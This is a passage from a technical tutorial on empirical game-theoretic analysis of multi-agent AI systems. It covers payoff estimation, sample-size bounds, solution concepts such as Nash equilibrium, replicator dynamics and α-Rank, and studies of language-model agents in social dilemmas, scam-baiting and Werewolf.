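
In the first row, the player is one agent using A, and the other player who chose A contributes six more. In general, the reduced game requires

$$k \binom{n+k-2}{n-1}$$

profiles. With five strategies, that is 350, compared with 23,751 for the full 25-agent game and 126 for a hierarchical reduction to five players.

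The additional profiles are useful because they capture free-riding by a single agent, which safety analysts often look for and which the security study could not represent. Wiedenbeck and Wellman also prove that, with deviation-preserving reduction, a profile in which all agents use the same strategy is an equilibrium of the reduced game if and only if it is an equilibrium of the full game.

For other profiles, the method is only an approximation, because it assumes that payoffs change smoothly with the number of agents using each strategy. Suppose a shared build system copes with nine agents playing Force but jams at ten. A reduced game that moves six agents at a time could put the threshold in the wrong place. A five-player game also cannot represent more than five strategies in use at once. In experiments, Wiedenbeck and Wellman found that the method approximated equilibria better than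 earlier reductions did, but they could test it only on medium-sized games, such as ones with 12 agents, because larger ones were too big to solve for comparison. For larger games, Wellman and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Brinkman that reduced markets of up to 216 agents to four or six players and found the resulting regret small relative to the variability of the models.

### Removing luck from the estimates

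The methods so far reduce the number of profiles. *Control variates* reduce the number of runs that each profile needs, by correcting for luck that the analyst can measure. Let $v$ be a player's payoff in a run, $w$ a measure of how favourable the conditions were, and $\omega$ the known long-run average of $w$. The corrected payoff is

$$\hat{v} = v - b\,(w - \omega),$$

where $b$ is the analyst's estimate of how much payoffs rise with each unit of $w$. The correction averages out to zero, so it does not bias the estimate if $b$ is set in advance. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), on evaluating agents that play games, gives the variance of the corrected payoff as

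$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{v}) = \mathrm{Var}(v) + b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w) - 2b\,\mathrm{Cov}(v, w).$$

The variance is lowest when $b = \mathrm{Cov}(v,w)/\mathrm{Var}(w)$. It is then $1-\rho^2$ times the original variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $v$ and $w$. A correlation of 0.7 therefore cuts the number of runs needed by about half.

Wellman's group used this method to study the supply-chain game from the Trading Agent Competition, in which each simulation took seven CPU-hours. Much of the noise came from swings in consumer demand. The group fitted a straight line relating payoff to demand and combined it with the known distribution of demand. They say this reduced the simulation required by up to 50%.

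For the repository, $w$ could be the difficulty of the assigned tasks, measured by how well a single agent does on them alone. The number of merge conflicts would be a bad choice, even though it probably correlates with payoff, because forcing causes conflicts and correcting for them would remove part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure. Estimating $b$ from the same runs that it corrects also introduces a slight bias. *A Control Variate Approach for Improving Efficiency of Ensemble Monte Carlo* (2008) advises against using separate pilot runs to avoid this bias, because it shrinks faster than the sampling error as runs accumulate. The bias might still matter with only a dozen or so sessions.

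### How many runs are enough

Suppose the payoff in any single run must lie in a range of width $c$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average payoff over $m$ independent runs differs from the true payoff by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2/c^2}$.

This covers one payoff, but an equilibrium depends on many. If each of 100 estimates has a 5% chance of missing by too much, about five of them probably will. The usual remedy is to choose $\delta$, the acceptable probability that *any* estimate misses, and divide it equally among all the payoffs. Writing $|\Gamma|$ for the number of payoffs to estimate, we need $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2/c^2} \le \delta/|\Gamma|$, which rearranges to

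$$m \ge \frac{c^2 \ln(2|\Gamma|/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

runs of each profile.

In the repository, scores run from 0 to 10, so $c = 10$. Symmetry leaves four payoffs to estimate (6, 8, 2 and 3 in the table). With $\delta = 0.05$, an error of at most $\epsilon = 0.5$ requires 1,016 sessions per profile, or 3,048 for the three distinct profiles. An error of at most 0.05 requires about 101,500 per profile. Reliably detecting a payoff difference of just over 0.1 takes this much precision, since one payoff estimate might be 0.05 too high and the other 0.05 too low. In the auction above, a difference of 0.1 ruled out a second equilibrium.

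If each session is an hour-long run of language-model agents, 3,048 sessions take 127 days when run one after another, and the more precise version takes nearly 35 years. Running sessions in parallel takes less time but doesn't reduce the cost. Larger games need far more sessions in total, even though the logarithm in the bound keeps the number per profile from growing much. For 20 agents with 5 strategies, the bound rises from 1,016 to 2,878 sessions per profile, but there are 10,626 profiles, so the total is over 30 million sessions.

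These figures assume independent runs. An analyst who writes 20 sets of tasks and runs each 50 times has 1,000 sessions but only 20 independent draws of tasks, so the estimates may reflect those 20 sets more than coding work in general. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, count the number of random conditions drawn separately from the number of simulations run. The same conditions can be used for every profile, so the analyst could draw 1,016 sets of tasks and run each set under all three profiles.

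### From payoff errors to equilibrium errors

Suppose every estimated payoff is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, where "the truth" means the average that the simulator would give over unlimited runs. Take a true equilibrium $\sigma$ and let player $i$ switch to some strategy $t$. At worst, the estimate makes $t$ look better by $\epsilon$ and $\sigma$ look worse by $\epsilon$, so

$$\hat{u}_i(t, \sigma_{-i}) - \hat{u}_i(\sigma) \;\le\; u_i(t, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) + 2\epsilon \;\le\; 2\epsilon.$$

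The last step holds because nobody gains by switching at a true equilibrium. Every true equilibrium therefore has an estimated regret of at most $2\epsilon$. By the same argument, a profile with an estimated regret of at most $2\epsilon$ has a true regret of at most $4\epsilon$, because the two regrets differ by at most $2\epsilon$. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove both bounds and show that they also hold when players randomise, because an average of payoff errors cannot exceed the largest error.

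The analyst should therefore list every profile with an estimated regret of up to $2\epsilon$. In the repository, the true regret is 2 for Wait/Wait, 1 for Force/Wait and 0 for Force/Force. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the cutoff is 1, and the estimated regret of Force/Wait could be from 0 to 2, so it might well stay on the list. To be sure of excluding it, the analyst needs an $\epsilon$ just below 0.25, which takes a little over 4,000 sessions per profile.

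A *spurious equilibrium* is a profile that is an equilibrium of the estimated game but not of the true one. Wellman and colleagues looked for approximate spurious equilibria in 100 random auction games, each with three bidders and 27 profiles. They identified the true equilibria using 10,000 samples per profile. With 100 samples per profile, they found many spurious equilibria, and the number fell steadily with 200, 500 and 1,000 samples.

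Spurious equilibria make it especially hard to estimate how bad the worst equilibrium is. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues point out that small payoff errors can add or remove equilibria, so the total payoff at the worst equilibrium of the estimated game may be far from its true value. The estimated harm at the worst equilibrium may be wrong for the same reason. However, every true equilibrium is on the analyst's list, so the most harmful profile on the list gives a cautious upper limit on the harm at any true equilibrium. In the repository, finding this limit requires also estimating the number of failing merges for each of the three profiles. Estimating seven quantities instead of four raises the requirement at $\epsilon = 0.5$ only from 1,016 sessions to 1,127.

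### Measuring uncertainty from the data

Hoeffding's bound has to hold for any simulator whose payoffs stay in the range, so it is usually looser than necessary for a particular one. The *bootstrap* instead uses the variation in the data. Wiedenbeck and co-authors applied it to regret in 2014, and Wellman and colleagues demonstrate it on an auction with two bidders, two goods and two strategies.

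They ran 20 samples per profile and solved the estimated game. In its one symmetric equilibrium, each bidder bids 0.3 of a good's added value with probability 0.35, and 0.7 of it otherwise. To check how much sampling error might have affected this result, they made new payoff tables. For each profile, they drew 20 payoffs at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and averaged them. The equilibrium had a regret of 0.14 in the first new table. Across all 50 new tables, the mean regret was 0.24, and about 95% of the tables gave a regret of 0.72 or less.

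This auction was simple enough to solve exactly, which showed that the true regret was only 0.01. The estimate was better than the bootstrap suggested, though well within the range it gave. A general bound guaranteed only that each estimated payoff was within about 5.63 of its true value, which is too loose to be useful in this game.

The bootstrap gives no such guarantee, however. Wiedenbeck and co-authors found that its regret estimates often matched the true values well, but Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that it can be too optimistic when the data are skewed or contain outliers. Coding agents may well produce such data. If one session in 200 ends with an agent deleting the other's work and both scoring zero, there is about a 90% chance that a sample of 20 sessions will include no such case, and resampling those sessions can't add one.

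### Using variance to save runs

Hoeffding's bound allows for the worst possible variance, $c^2/4$, which occurs when every run gives either the highest or the lowest possible payoff with equal probability. Real scores usually vary less. Bennett's inequality takes the variance into account. If $V$ is the largest variance of any payoff in the table, then according to Cousins and colleagues it is enough to have

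$$m \ge 2 \ln\!\left(\frac{2|\Gamma|}{\delta}\right) \left( \frac{c}{3\epsilon} + \frac{V}{\epsilon^2} \right)$$

runs per profile. An analyst seldom knows $V$ beforehand, so Cousins and colleagues also derive a bound that uses the variance measured in the runs, at the cost of some extra samples. The table below applies all three bounds to the repository, supposing that session scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 ($V = 2.25$). The last column is the most that the measured-variance bound is likely to require.

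| Largest error allowed | Hoeffding | Bennett, variance known | Variance measured from the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,016 | 160 | 648 |
| 0.25 | 4,061 | 501 | 1,492 |
| 0.05 | 101,504 | 9,813 | 15,347 |

Not knowing the variance greatly increases the number of runs required at low precision, but only modestly at high precision. If the scores were as variable as possible, Bennett's bound would require slightly more runs than Hoeffding's.

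Adaptive sampling reduces the number of runs further by running some profiles fewer times than others. In *progressive sampling with pruning*, the analyst runs every profile a small number of times, drops those that need no more runs, and runs the rest in a larger batch. Cousins and colleagues drop a profile once they have estimated its payoffs precisely enough. This saves many runs if only a few profiles have noisy payoffs, but few if nearly all have payoffs with close to the maximum variance.

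Another rule is to stop sampling strategies that can no longer affect the equilibria. *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) does this by dropping strategies that are clearly worse than another strategy whatever the other players do. For random two-player games with 30 strategies each, sampling everything equally to an accuracy of 0.125 took 28.4 million samples under Hoeffding's bound. Pruning reduced this to 16.7 million, or 13.8 million with a variance-based bound. With only five strategies each, pruning increased the total from 540,000 to 830,000, although in both cases the pruned estimates were also more accurate than the target.

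The repository has two strategies and three distinct profiles, so there is almost nothing to prune. Its analyst would probably save more simulation runs by correcting for task difficulty, or by accepting an error just under 0.25, which is small enough to distinguish the only equilibrium from the other profiles in the table.

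## Solving the estimated game and reading the result

Once the payoff table is filled in, the analyst has to decide what to compute from it. The usual choice is Nash equilibrium, but it identifies only the profiles in which no player can gain by changing just their own strategy. A safety analyst may also want to know how badly a player can do against an attacker, which outcomes agents could sustain if they shared a signal, or what mix of strategies a population of agents will end up with as users copy whatever works. Each of these questions has its own *solution concept*, a rule for picking out outcomes of a game.

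### Nash, worst-case and correlated solutions

Every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. Nash equilibrium suits settings where each agent has a separate owner who can change it and has time to look for improvements. Wellman and colleagues also describe scoring a single strategy by how much a player loses from using it while everyone else plays the equilibrium. In the repository, Waiting loses 1 because it earns 2 against an agent that Forces, while Forcing earns 3.

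A *maximin* strategy gives a player the best guarantee against whatever the others do. The guaranteed amount, called the safety value, is

$$\max_{\sigma_i} \min_{s_{-i}} u_i(\sigma_i, s_{-i}).$$

An agent that Waits could get as little as 2, while one that Forces always gets at least 3, so the safety value in the repository is 3. This is the right calculation when the other agents are attackers or completely unknown, but it is too pessimistic when they have goals of their own, because they will rarely choose whatever hurts the agent most. In a Stag Hunt, an agent that plans for the worst case always defects, even if its partner would have cooperated.

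In a *correlated equilibrium*, players may base their choices on a shared source of randomness. For example, a device could draw a strategy profile from a known distribution and show each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying the device. In the concert game, the two players could toss a coin and both go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. Each then averages 2.5, compared with 1.2 when they randomise separately, and neither would want to ignore the coin. This concept is appropriate when agents can see a common signal, such as the same price feed or scheduler. Agents that run on the same model might also make correlated choices without exchanging messages. A shared signal doesn't help in the repository example, because forcing is better whatever the other agent does, so an agent would disobey any instruction to Wait.

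### How strategies spread

All three concepts describe fixed points and leave out how anyone gets there. *Replicator dynamics* start from a population in which each member uses one strategy, and let the strategies that earn more than average grow. Write $x_s$ for the share of the population using strategy $s$, $f_s(x)$ for what that strategy earns on average against the current population, and $\bar f(x)$ for the average over everyone. Then

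$$\dot{x}_s = x_s\left(f_s(x) - \bar f(x)\right),$$

where $\dot{x}_s$ is the rate at which the share changes. For calculations, analysts usually take discrete steps of size $r$:

$$x_s^{\text{new}} = x_s\left[1 + r\left(f_s(x) - \bar f(x)\right)\right].$$

Suppose many companies run pairs of coding agents, and users copy the settings that have scored well elsewhere. Let $x$ be the share of agents that Wait, and suppose agents meet at random. An agent that Waits earns $6x + 2(1-x) = 2 + 4x$, and one that Forces earns $8x + 3(1-x) = 3 + 5x$. Forcing earns $1 + x$ more at every value of $x$, so it always spreads.

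Initially, 90% of agents Wait. They earn 5.6, the agents that Force earn 7.5, and the average is 5.79. With $r = 0.1$, the new share of Waiting is $0.9 \times [1 + 0.1 \times (5.6 - 5.79)]$, or about 0.883. The share falls below half after 14 steps and below 1% after 52. Each user who switches gains, yet the average score falls at every step, from 5.79 at the start to 3 once everyone Forces. The two agents in a repository then have a combined payoff of 6, half of the 12 they would have if everyone Waited.

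A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if a small group of newcomers using another strategy cannot invade. Either it earns more against itself than the other strategy earns against it, or those payoffs are equal and it earns more against the other strategy than that strategy earns against itself. Forcing is evolutionarily stable because it earns 3 against itself, while Waiting earns only 2 against it. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium when all players use it, but some Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable. In the concert game, players who randomise separately are in equilibrium, but under replicator dynamics any small disturbance moves the two populations towards one concert or the other.

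Analysts also use the discrete equation to search for equilibria. CoopEval, a benchmark for language models in social dilemmas, applies replicator dynamics too. The search can cycle forever, so Wellman and colleagues recommend starting it from many different mixtures, checking the regret of the mixture where it stops, and keeping another algorithm as a backup.

### Ranking strategies with α-Rank

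Replicator dynamics become hard to interpret with more than three or four strategies. For larger games, *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) proposes measuring how much time evolving populations spend at each strategy profile, which is meaningful even if the populations keep cycling between profiles. The paper objects to using Nash equilibria for this purpose because they are hard to compute, a game may have many with no good way to choose between them, and adaptive processes do not always converge to one.

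The underlying model has one population of $m$ individuals for each player in the game. At almost any time, everyone in a population uses the same strategy. Occasionally one individual tries a new strategy, which either takes over that population or dies out before anyone tries another. The method has five steps.

1. Estimate the payoff table.
2. Treat each strategy profile as a state of a Markov chain, a process that jumps between states with fixed probabilities.
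3. Calculate the probability of each jump in which one population changes strategy. If the change would raise that player's payoff by $d$ (negative for a loss), the probability is

$$\eta\,\frac{1 - e^{-\alpha d}}{1 - e^{-\alpha m d}},$$

 or $\eta/m$ if $d = 0$. Here $\eta$ is one divided by the number of possible changes, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly selection favours higher payoffs.
4. Find the share of time that the chain spends in each state in the long run.
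5. Rank the profiles by these shares, then repeat with larger values of $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing.

With 51 individuals per population and $\alpha = 0.1$, the chain for the repository game has a 9% chance at each step of moving from Wait/Wait to Force/Wait, and about four chances in a million of moving back. It spends 98.7% of its time at Force/Force. With weaker selection, at $\alpha = 0.02$, it spends 56% of its time there. At $\alpha = 0$, payoffs have no effect, and the chain spends a quarter of its time at each of the four profiles.

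The advantage over a simple rating is clearest when strategies beat one another in a cycle. Elo, the rating system used in chess, gives each player a single number, so it cannot predict which strategy wins in rock-paper-scissors. α-Rank has been used to rank 56 snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero taken during its training. It mostly puts late snapshots at the top, but it places one from 86.4% of the way through training fifth, ahead of several that had trained for longer.

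Errors in the payoffs carry over to the ranking. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, studied the limit in which $\alpha$ is infinite, where only the direction of each gain matters. If payoffs lie between $-M$ and $M$ and the smallest gain or loss from any switch is $\Delta$, the ranking is exactly right with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

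$$N > \frac{8M^2}{\Delta^2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2|S|K}{\delta}\right)$$

runs of each profile, where $|S|$ is the number of profiles and $K$ the number of players. The repository's smallest gap is 1, so at $\delta = 0.05$ it needs 1,154 sessions per profile. With a gap of 0.1 it would need a hundred times as many. As analysts rarely know the gap beforehand, Rowland and colleagues also give a procedure that keeps simulating each pair of profiles until their confidence intervals no longer overlap. If two payoffs are exactly equal, it may never stop.

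### When there are several equilibria

All of these methods select Force/Force in the repository game, but they give different results for games in which no strategy is always best. The table compares the repository game with the Stag Hunt from the first section, in which each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

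| Method | Repository | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | both Force | both cooperate; both defect; each cooperates with probability 2/3 |
| Maximin | Force, which guarantees 3 | defect, which guarantees 2 |
| Correlated equilibrium | both Force | any of the Nash equilibria, or a signal that chooses between them |
| Replicator dynamics | all Force, from any mixed start | all cooperate if more than 2/3 do at the start; all defect if fewer do |
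| α-Rank ($\alpha = 0.1$, $m = 51$) | both Force 98.7% of the time | both defect 99.3% of the time |

In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation (the good outcome) and mutual defection (the bad one) are both Nash equilibria, and the equilibrium concept gives no reason to expect one over the other. Under replicator dynamics, the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators. If every starting share is equally likely, the population ends up defecting two times in three. α-Rank selects mutual defection, because a lone defector loses only 1 by abandoning mutual cooperation while a lone cooperator loses 2 by abandoning mutual defection. But this result depends on the setting of $\alpha$. In the infinite-$\alpha$ version, the sizes of those losses don't matter and the two outcomes tie. Reporting only the top-ranked profile would hide all of this, so it is safer to list every equilibrium found,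 along with the harm at each and the starting points that lead to it.

The other figure worth reporting is how much the players lose at an equilibrium. The *price of anarchy* is the highest total payoff in the game divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. It is 2 in both the repository (12/6) and the Stag Hunt (8/4). The *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead. It is still 2 in the repository, but 1 in the Stag Hunt, where the best outcome is itself an equilibrium. The two games therefore need different remedies. In the Stag Hunt, agents need only come to trust one another, but in the repository somebody has to change the payoffs or the options.

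Neither ratio includes harm to outsiders. The petrol stations earn their highest total payoff as a cartel, so a high price of anarchy means that competition is saving motorists money.

### Strategies written by language models

Willis and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then made the programs compete under selection. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds and used the first section's payoffs ($T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$). Each player had an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude and drew one of that attitude's programs at random before every match.

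Selection followed a *Moran process*, a model of evolution in a small population. Twelve players all play one another. The process then copies one player, chosen with probability proportional to total payoff, and the copy replaces a player chosen at random. This repeats until only one attitude is left. Willis and colleagues ran it 100 times for each condition, starting either with four players of each attitude or with eight aggressive players and two of each of the other attitudes. If payoffs made no difference, aggression would take over in 33% of runs with the equal start and 67% of runs with the mostly aggressive start.

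In the payoffs estimated for ChatGPT-4o, two cooperative players earned 3.00 each per round, and two aggressive players earned 1.81 each. When the two kinds met, the aggressive player earned 2.09 and the cooperative one 1.55. The programs are conditional, and cooperative ones retaliate, so aggression against them earns less than cooperation. This makes the choice between the two attitudes a Stag Hunt, although a single round is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Aggression is still the best response to aggression, so it is evolutionarily stable.

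It took over in 14% of runs from the equal start and 66% from the aggressive majority. The second figure is almost exactly the rate expected by chance, because selection initially favours neither strategy. In the payoff table, average payoffs per round summed over 11 opponents come to 21.37 for an aggressive player in the starting group of eight and 21.38 for a cooperative player.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran the same process 500 times per condition with four newer models. The next table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive players. "Revised" means that the model had criticised and rewritten its strategy before the competition.

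| Model | Equal start, first draft | Equal start, revised | Aggressive majority, first draft | Aggressive majority, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 | 19 | 66 | 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 16 | 36 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 23 | 12 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 21 | 24 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 27 | 36 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 4 | 22 | 28 |
| *Chance* | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

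In both studies, aggression usually does worse than chance. In the newer one, cooperation was the most common winner from an equal start in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral players narrowly won the other two. Revision generally helps aggressive strategies in both studies, and both papers treat this as a danger. The payoffs suggest that the danger is smaller than the table implies, because revision made an aggressive takeover more likely but much less harmful to the players. Revised "aggressive" programs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 2.43 per round against each other, while the first drafts earned 1.00, the payoff from constant defection.

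Several of these takeovers also happened when aggression was not a best response to anything. After revision, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive programs did worse than its cooperative ones against every attitude, but they still took over in 49% of the runs that started with an aggressive majority. Replicator dynamics would have eliminated them. In a population of 12, a slightly worse strategy can take over by chance, and without mutation a strategy that dies out never returns. The final state, which both studies call an equilibrium, therefore need not be a Nash equilibrium.

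Both studies also tested noise, a 10% chance that a player's move flips. In the newer study, noise increased aggressive takeovers from an equal start for all 12 combinations, raising the average from 13% to 29%. With an aggressive majority at the start, the average rose from 42% to 65%. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, since a victim can't tell exploitation from an accident. The averages both end up close to chance, so they are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that noise mainly shrinks the payoff differences that selection acts on.

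The studies are harder to compare on differences between developers. Zúñiga Bolívar found that the developer best predicted the outcome, with Gemini 2.5 Flash reaching 77% aggressive takeovers in its worst condition. But each developer's model also coded its own strategies, whereas ChatGPT-4o coded all of them in the original study, so some of the difference may come from programming. The two Google models also differed a lot from each other. All 500 runs in a condition reuse the same 75 programs, so the extra runs reduce the effect of chance in the selection process but not in which programs the model wrote.

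*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), a follow-up by Willis and co-authors, reached a much more pessimistic result. In it, users copy the peers who earn most in three group dilemmas, such as paying into a common fund. Selfish strategies came to dominate larger groups in all three. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the dilemmas. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the selection method explains the conflicting results. The games may matter as much, because retaliation in a two-player match hurts only the defector, while withholding a contribution in a group of hundreds hurts everybody.

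### Scammers against bots that waste their time

Some AI agents face opponents who want them to fail, so the worst-case calculation is appropriate for them. *Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) simulated calls between a scammer who wants a victim's card details and a "baiter", a bot that poses as a victim to keep the scammer on the line. GPT-4, Mixtral and DeepSeek each played both sides of 100 calls of up to 50 turns. On every turn, the scammer chose one of ten tactics, such as urgency or reassurance, and the baiter chose one of ten others, such as delay or answering with questions. Both could see the results of the previous 20 games.

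The scammer's payoff on a turn rises with the personal details it has obtained so far and falls as the call gets longer. It includes bonuses of 100 for a complete set of card details and 15 for hanging up early. The baiter's payoff is the negative of this, which makes the game *zero-sum*. In a two-player zero-sum game, the maximin strategies are also the Nash equilibrium strategies, and every equilibrium gives the same payoffs, so the choice between equilibria matters little.

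Let $a_{ij}$ be the scammer's average payoff over all turns on which it used tactic $i$ and the baiter used tactic $j$, and let $y_j$ be the probability that the baiter uses $j$. The baiter's best mixture solves a linear programme, a kind of optimisation that computers handle easily:

$$\min_{y,\,w} \; w \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \ge \sum_j a_{ij}\,y_j \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_j y_j = 1, \qquad y_j \ge 0.$$

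Here $w$ is the highest average payoff the scammer can get with any tactic, and the baiter minimises it. A second programme finds the scammer's mixture, and both programmes give the same value.

| Model | Value to the scammer per turn | Calls the scammer won | Distance from equilibrium, baiter's actual play | Distance from equilibrium, random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0 | 41% | 0.102 | 0.503 |
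| GPT-4 | 0.067 | 49% | 0.206 | 0.296 |
| Mixtral | 0.978 | 88% | 0.158 | 0.222 |

The distances are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are zero when two distributions are identical. DeepSeek's baiter answered with questions on 70% of turns, compared with 72% in its equilibrium mixture. GPT-4's baiter gave invented information on 14% of turns, compared with 54% at equilibrium. All three baiters were 29% to 80% closer to equilibrium than random choice would have been.

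Three models are too few to establish Basta and colleagues' conclusion that baiters that play closer to equilibrium do better, and the paper's own measurements of distance from equilibrium don't support it. Mixtral's baiter was closer to its equilibrium than GPT-4's but lost 88% of its calls, compared with 49% for GPT-4's. Each model also has its own payoff table and equilibrium, and each baiter faced a scammer run by the same model, so DeepSeek's good record could partly reflect a weak scammer.

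A more serious problem is that the payoff table confuses a tactic's effect with its timing, because nobody assigned the tactics at random and the scammer's payoff accumulates over the call. A baiting tactic that models tend to use late, when the scammer already has most of the card number, will look bad even if it does no damage. Running calls with fixed pairs of strategies, as in direct estimation, would avoid this problem. Basta and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over turns ignores the order of moves, and that a real scammer who has other victims to call is not in a zero-sum game.

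### Why a Werewolf ranking avoids Nash equilibrium

An equilibrium can also be used to weight test results, without claiming that anyone plays it. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to rank eight language models at Werewolf, an eight-player game of deception. Two secret werewolves try to eliminate the villagers, including a Seer, who can check identities, and a Doctor, who can protect people. A plain win rate is misleading because some roles win more often than others.

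The researchers therefore built a second game on top of the results of 31,472 matches. It has three players. Two of them each pick a language model, and the third picks a role. If $v(a, r)$ is the win rate of model $a$ in role $r$, the payoffs are

$$u_A = v(a_A, r) - v(a_B, r), \qquad u_B = -u_A, \qquad u_{\text{role}} = |u_A|.$$

The role player gets the highest payoff by choosing roles on which the two models' performance differs. This prevents a model from getting a high rating by doing well in roles where every model does well.

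A Nash equilibrium of this game might put all its weight on the single role that separates models best. The ranking would then depend on the matches in that role, including any luck in their results. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead use the *maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium*, which spreads its weight over as many models and roles as the equilibrium conditions allow. This also avoids the problem of multiple equilibria, because any mixture of two correlated equilibria is itself a correlated equilibrium, so exactly one has the highest entropy. As a further precaution, before solving the game they replace each difference in win rates with the probability that one model is really better than the other, which moves towards one half when the data are noisy.

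Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first and GPT-5 mini last. Elo and two voting methods ranked all eight models the same way, so the choice of solution concept made little difference here. There were no cycles among the models for a more elaborate method to resolve. Random samples of only 1,000 matches contained about two cycles on average, so a smaller study might have found intransitive results that were just noise. For a safety analyst, the overall rating is less useful than its breakdown by role, because a high score as a werewolf means a model is good at deceiving other models.

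### Do agents have to play an equilibrium?

A deployed agent may not play an equilibrium. GPT-4's baiter played far from equilibrium, and 100 games of experience reduced the distance by only 13%. Language models can also choose badly, follow instructions that lower their payoff, or cooperate because of their training. An analyst who predicts behaviour from the payoff table alone could therefore be wrong about every agent in the system.

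The usual reply, as in the first section, is that developers and users keep the agents that get results. Replicator dynamics make this argument precise: if they converge to a stable point, that point is a Nash equilibrium, even if no agent computed it. On this view, a test in which today's models choose Wait does not refute a prediction of Forcing, since users may not have had time to learn the payoff from Forcing.

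The reply also holds only if selection acts on the payoffs in the table. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* assumes that users can see how much their peers earn, and leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and anything else users might care about. A company that values smooth teamwork might drop an agent that Forces even if it scores well, in which case the analyst would need a different payoff. Small populations also weaken the prediction, as the takeovers by inferior aggressive programs show.

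How quickly the agents change strategy also matters. In the repository example, Waiting took 14 steps to lose its majority. If a step takes a day, Forcing will be the norm within a month. If a step takes a quarter, new models will have changed the payoffs several times before Forcing becomes the norm, and the agents may remain a mixture of Waiting and Forcing throughout, with average scores drifting down from 5.79 towards 3. The analyst should then measure failing merges at several such mixtures as well as at the equilibrium.

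## Searching for strategies the analyst did not list

So far, each agent in the repository either always Waits or always Forces. Suppose the analyst adds a conditional rule, Reciprocate, which Waits on the first merge and then copies the other agent's previous move. Against an agent that Waits, or one that also Reciprocates, it Waits throughout and earns 6 per merge. Against an agent that Forces, it earns 2 on the first merge and 3 on each of the other nine, an average of 2.9. The agent that Forces earns 8 once and 3 nine times, an average of 3.5. The table gives the row agent's payoff.

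| | Against Wait | Against Force | Against Reciprocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| **Force** | 8 | 3 | 3.5 |
| **Reciprocate** | 6 | 2.9 | 6 |

Force/Force is still an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to Reciprocate would earn 2.9 instead of 3. But Reciprocate/Reciprocate is now an equilibrium too, since switching to Force would lower an agent's payoff from 6 to 3.5. Without Reciprocate on the list, the analyst would have concluded that agents will Force unless somebody changes the payoffs or the options, when starting out Reciprocating may be enough to prevent it.

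Not many of them have to. In a population where a share $r$ of agents Reciprocate and the rest Force, Reciprocate earns more when

$$6r + 2.9(1-r) > 3.5r + 3(1-r),$$

which means $r > 1/26$, or about 4%. Under replicator dynamics, Reciprocate then takes over.

The good outcome is less secure than this suggests. When nobody Forces, Wait and Reciprocate earn the same, so the share of Wait can drift upwards. Against a population in which a share $w$ Wait and the rest Reciprocate, Force earns $8w + 3.5(1-w)$. When $w$ is above 5/9, this exceeds the 6 that the other two strategies earn when nobody Forces. Users who delete the retaliation rule because their agents never seem to need it could therefore make Force profitable again.

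The new strategy also increases the number of sessions needed to estimate the game. Force/Force remains an equilibrium by a payoff difference of only 0.1, and if the sign of that difference were reversed, Reciprocate could spread from any starting share. There are now nine payoffs, and estimating each to within 0.05 takes about 118,000 sessions per profile under Hoeffding's bound, or 706,000 for the six distinct profiles. An analyst might reasonably decide that distinguishing a 4% threshold from no threshold doesn't justify running that many sessions.

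### Adding best responses one at a time

Strategy exploration is the search for new strategies to add to an empirical game. One method is the *double oracle*, which McMahan and co-authors introduced in 2003 for two-player zero-sum games. It also extends to other games.

1. Start with a few strategies for each player and estimate the payoff table.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of this restricted game.
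3. For each player, search everything the simulator accepts for a best response to what the others play in that equilibrium. The search procedure is the "oracle".
4. If no best response earns more than the player already gets, stop. Otherwise, add the new strategies, simulate the new profiles and return to step 2.

If the search in step 3 is exact, the profile at which the method stops remains an equilibrium when every strategy is available. In practice the search is approximate. Early work on auctions used genetic algorithms and simple reinforcement learning for this search, and Wellman and colleagues report that the resulting bidding strategies beat earlier hand-written ones. PSRO (policy-space response oracles) instead trains a neural network against opponents drawn from a chosen mix of the strategies found so far.

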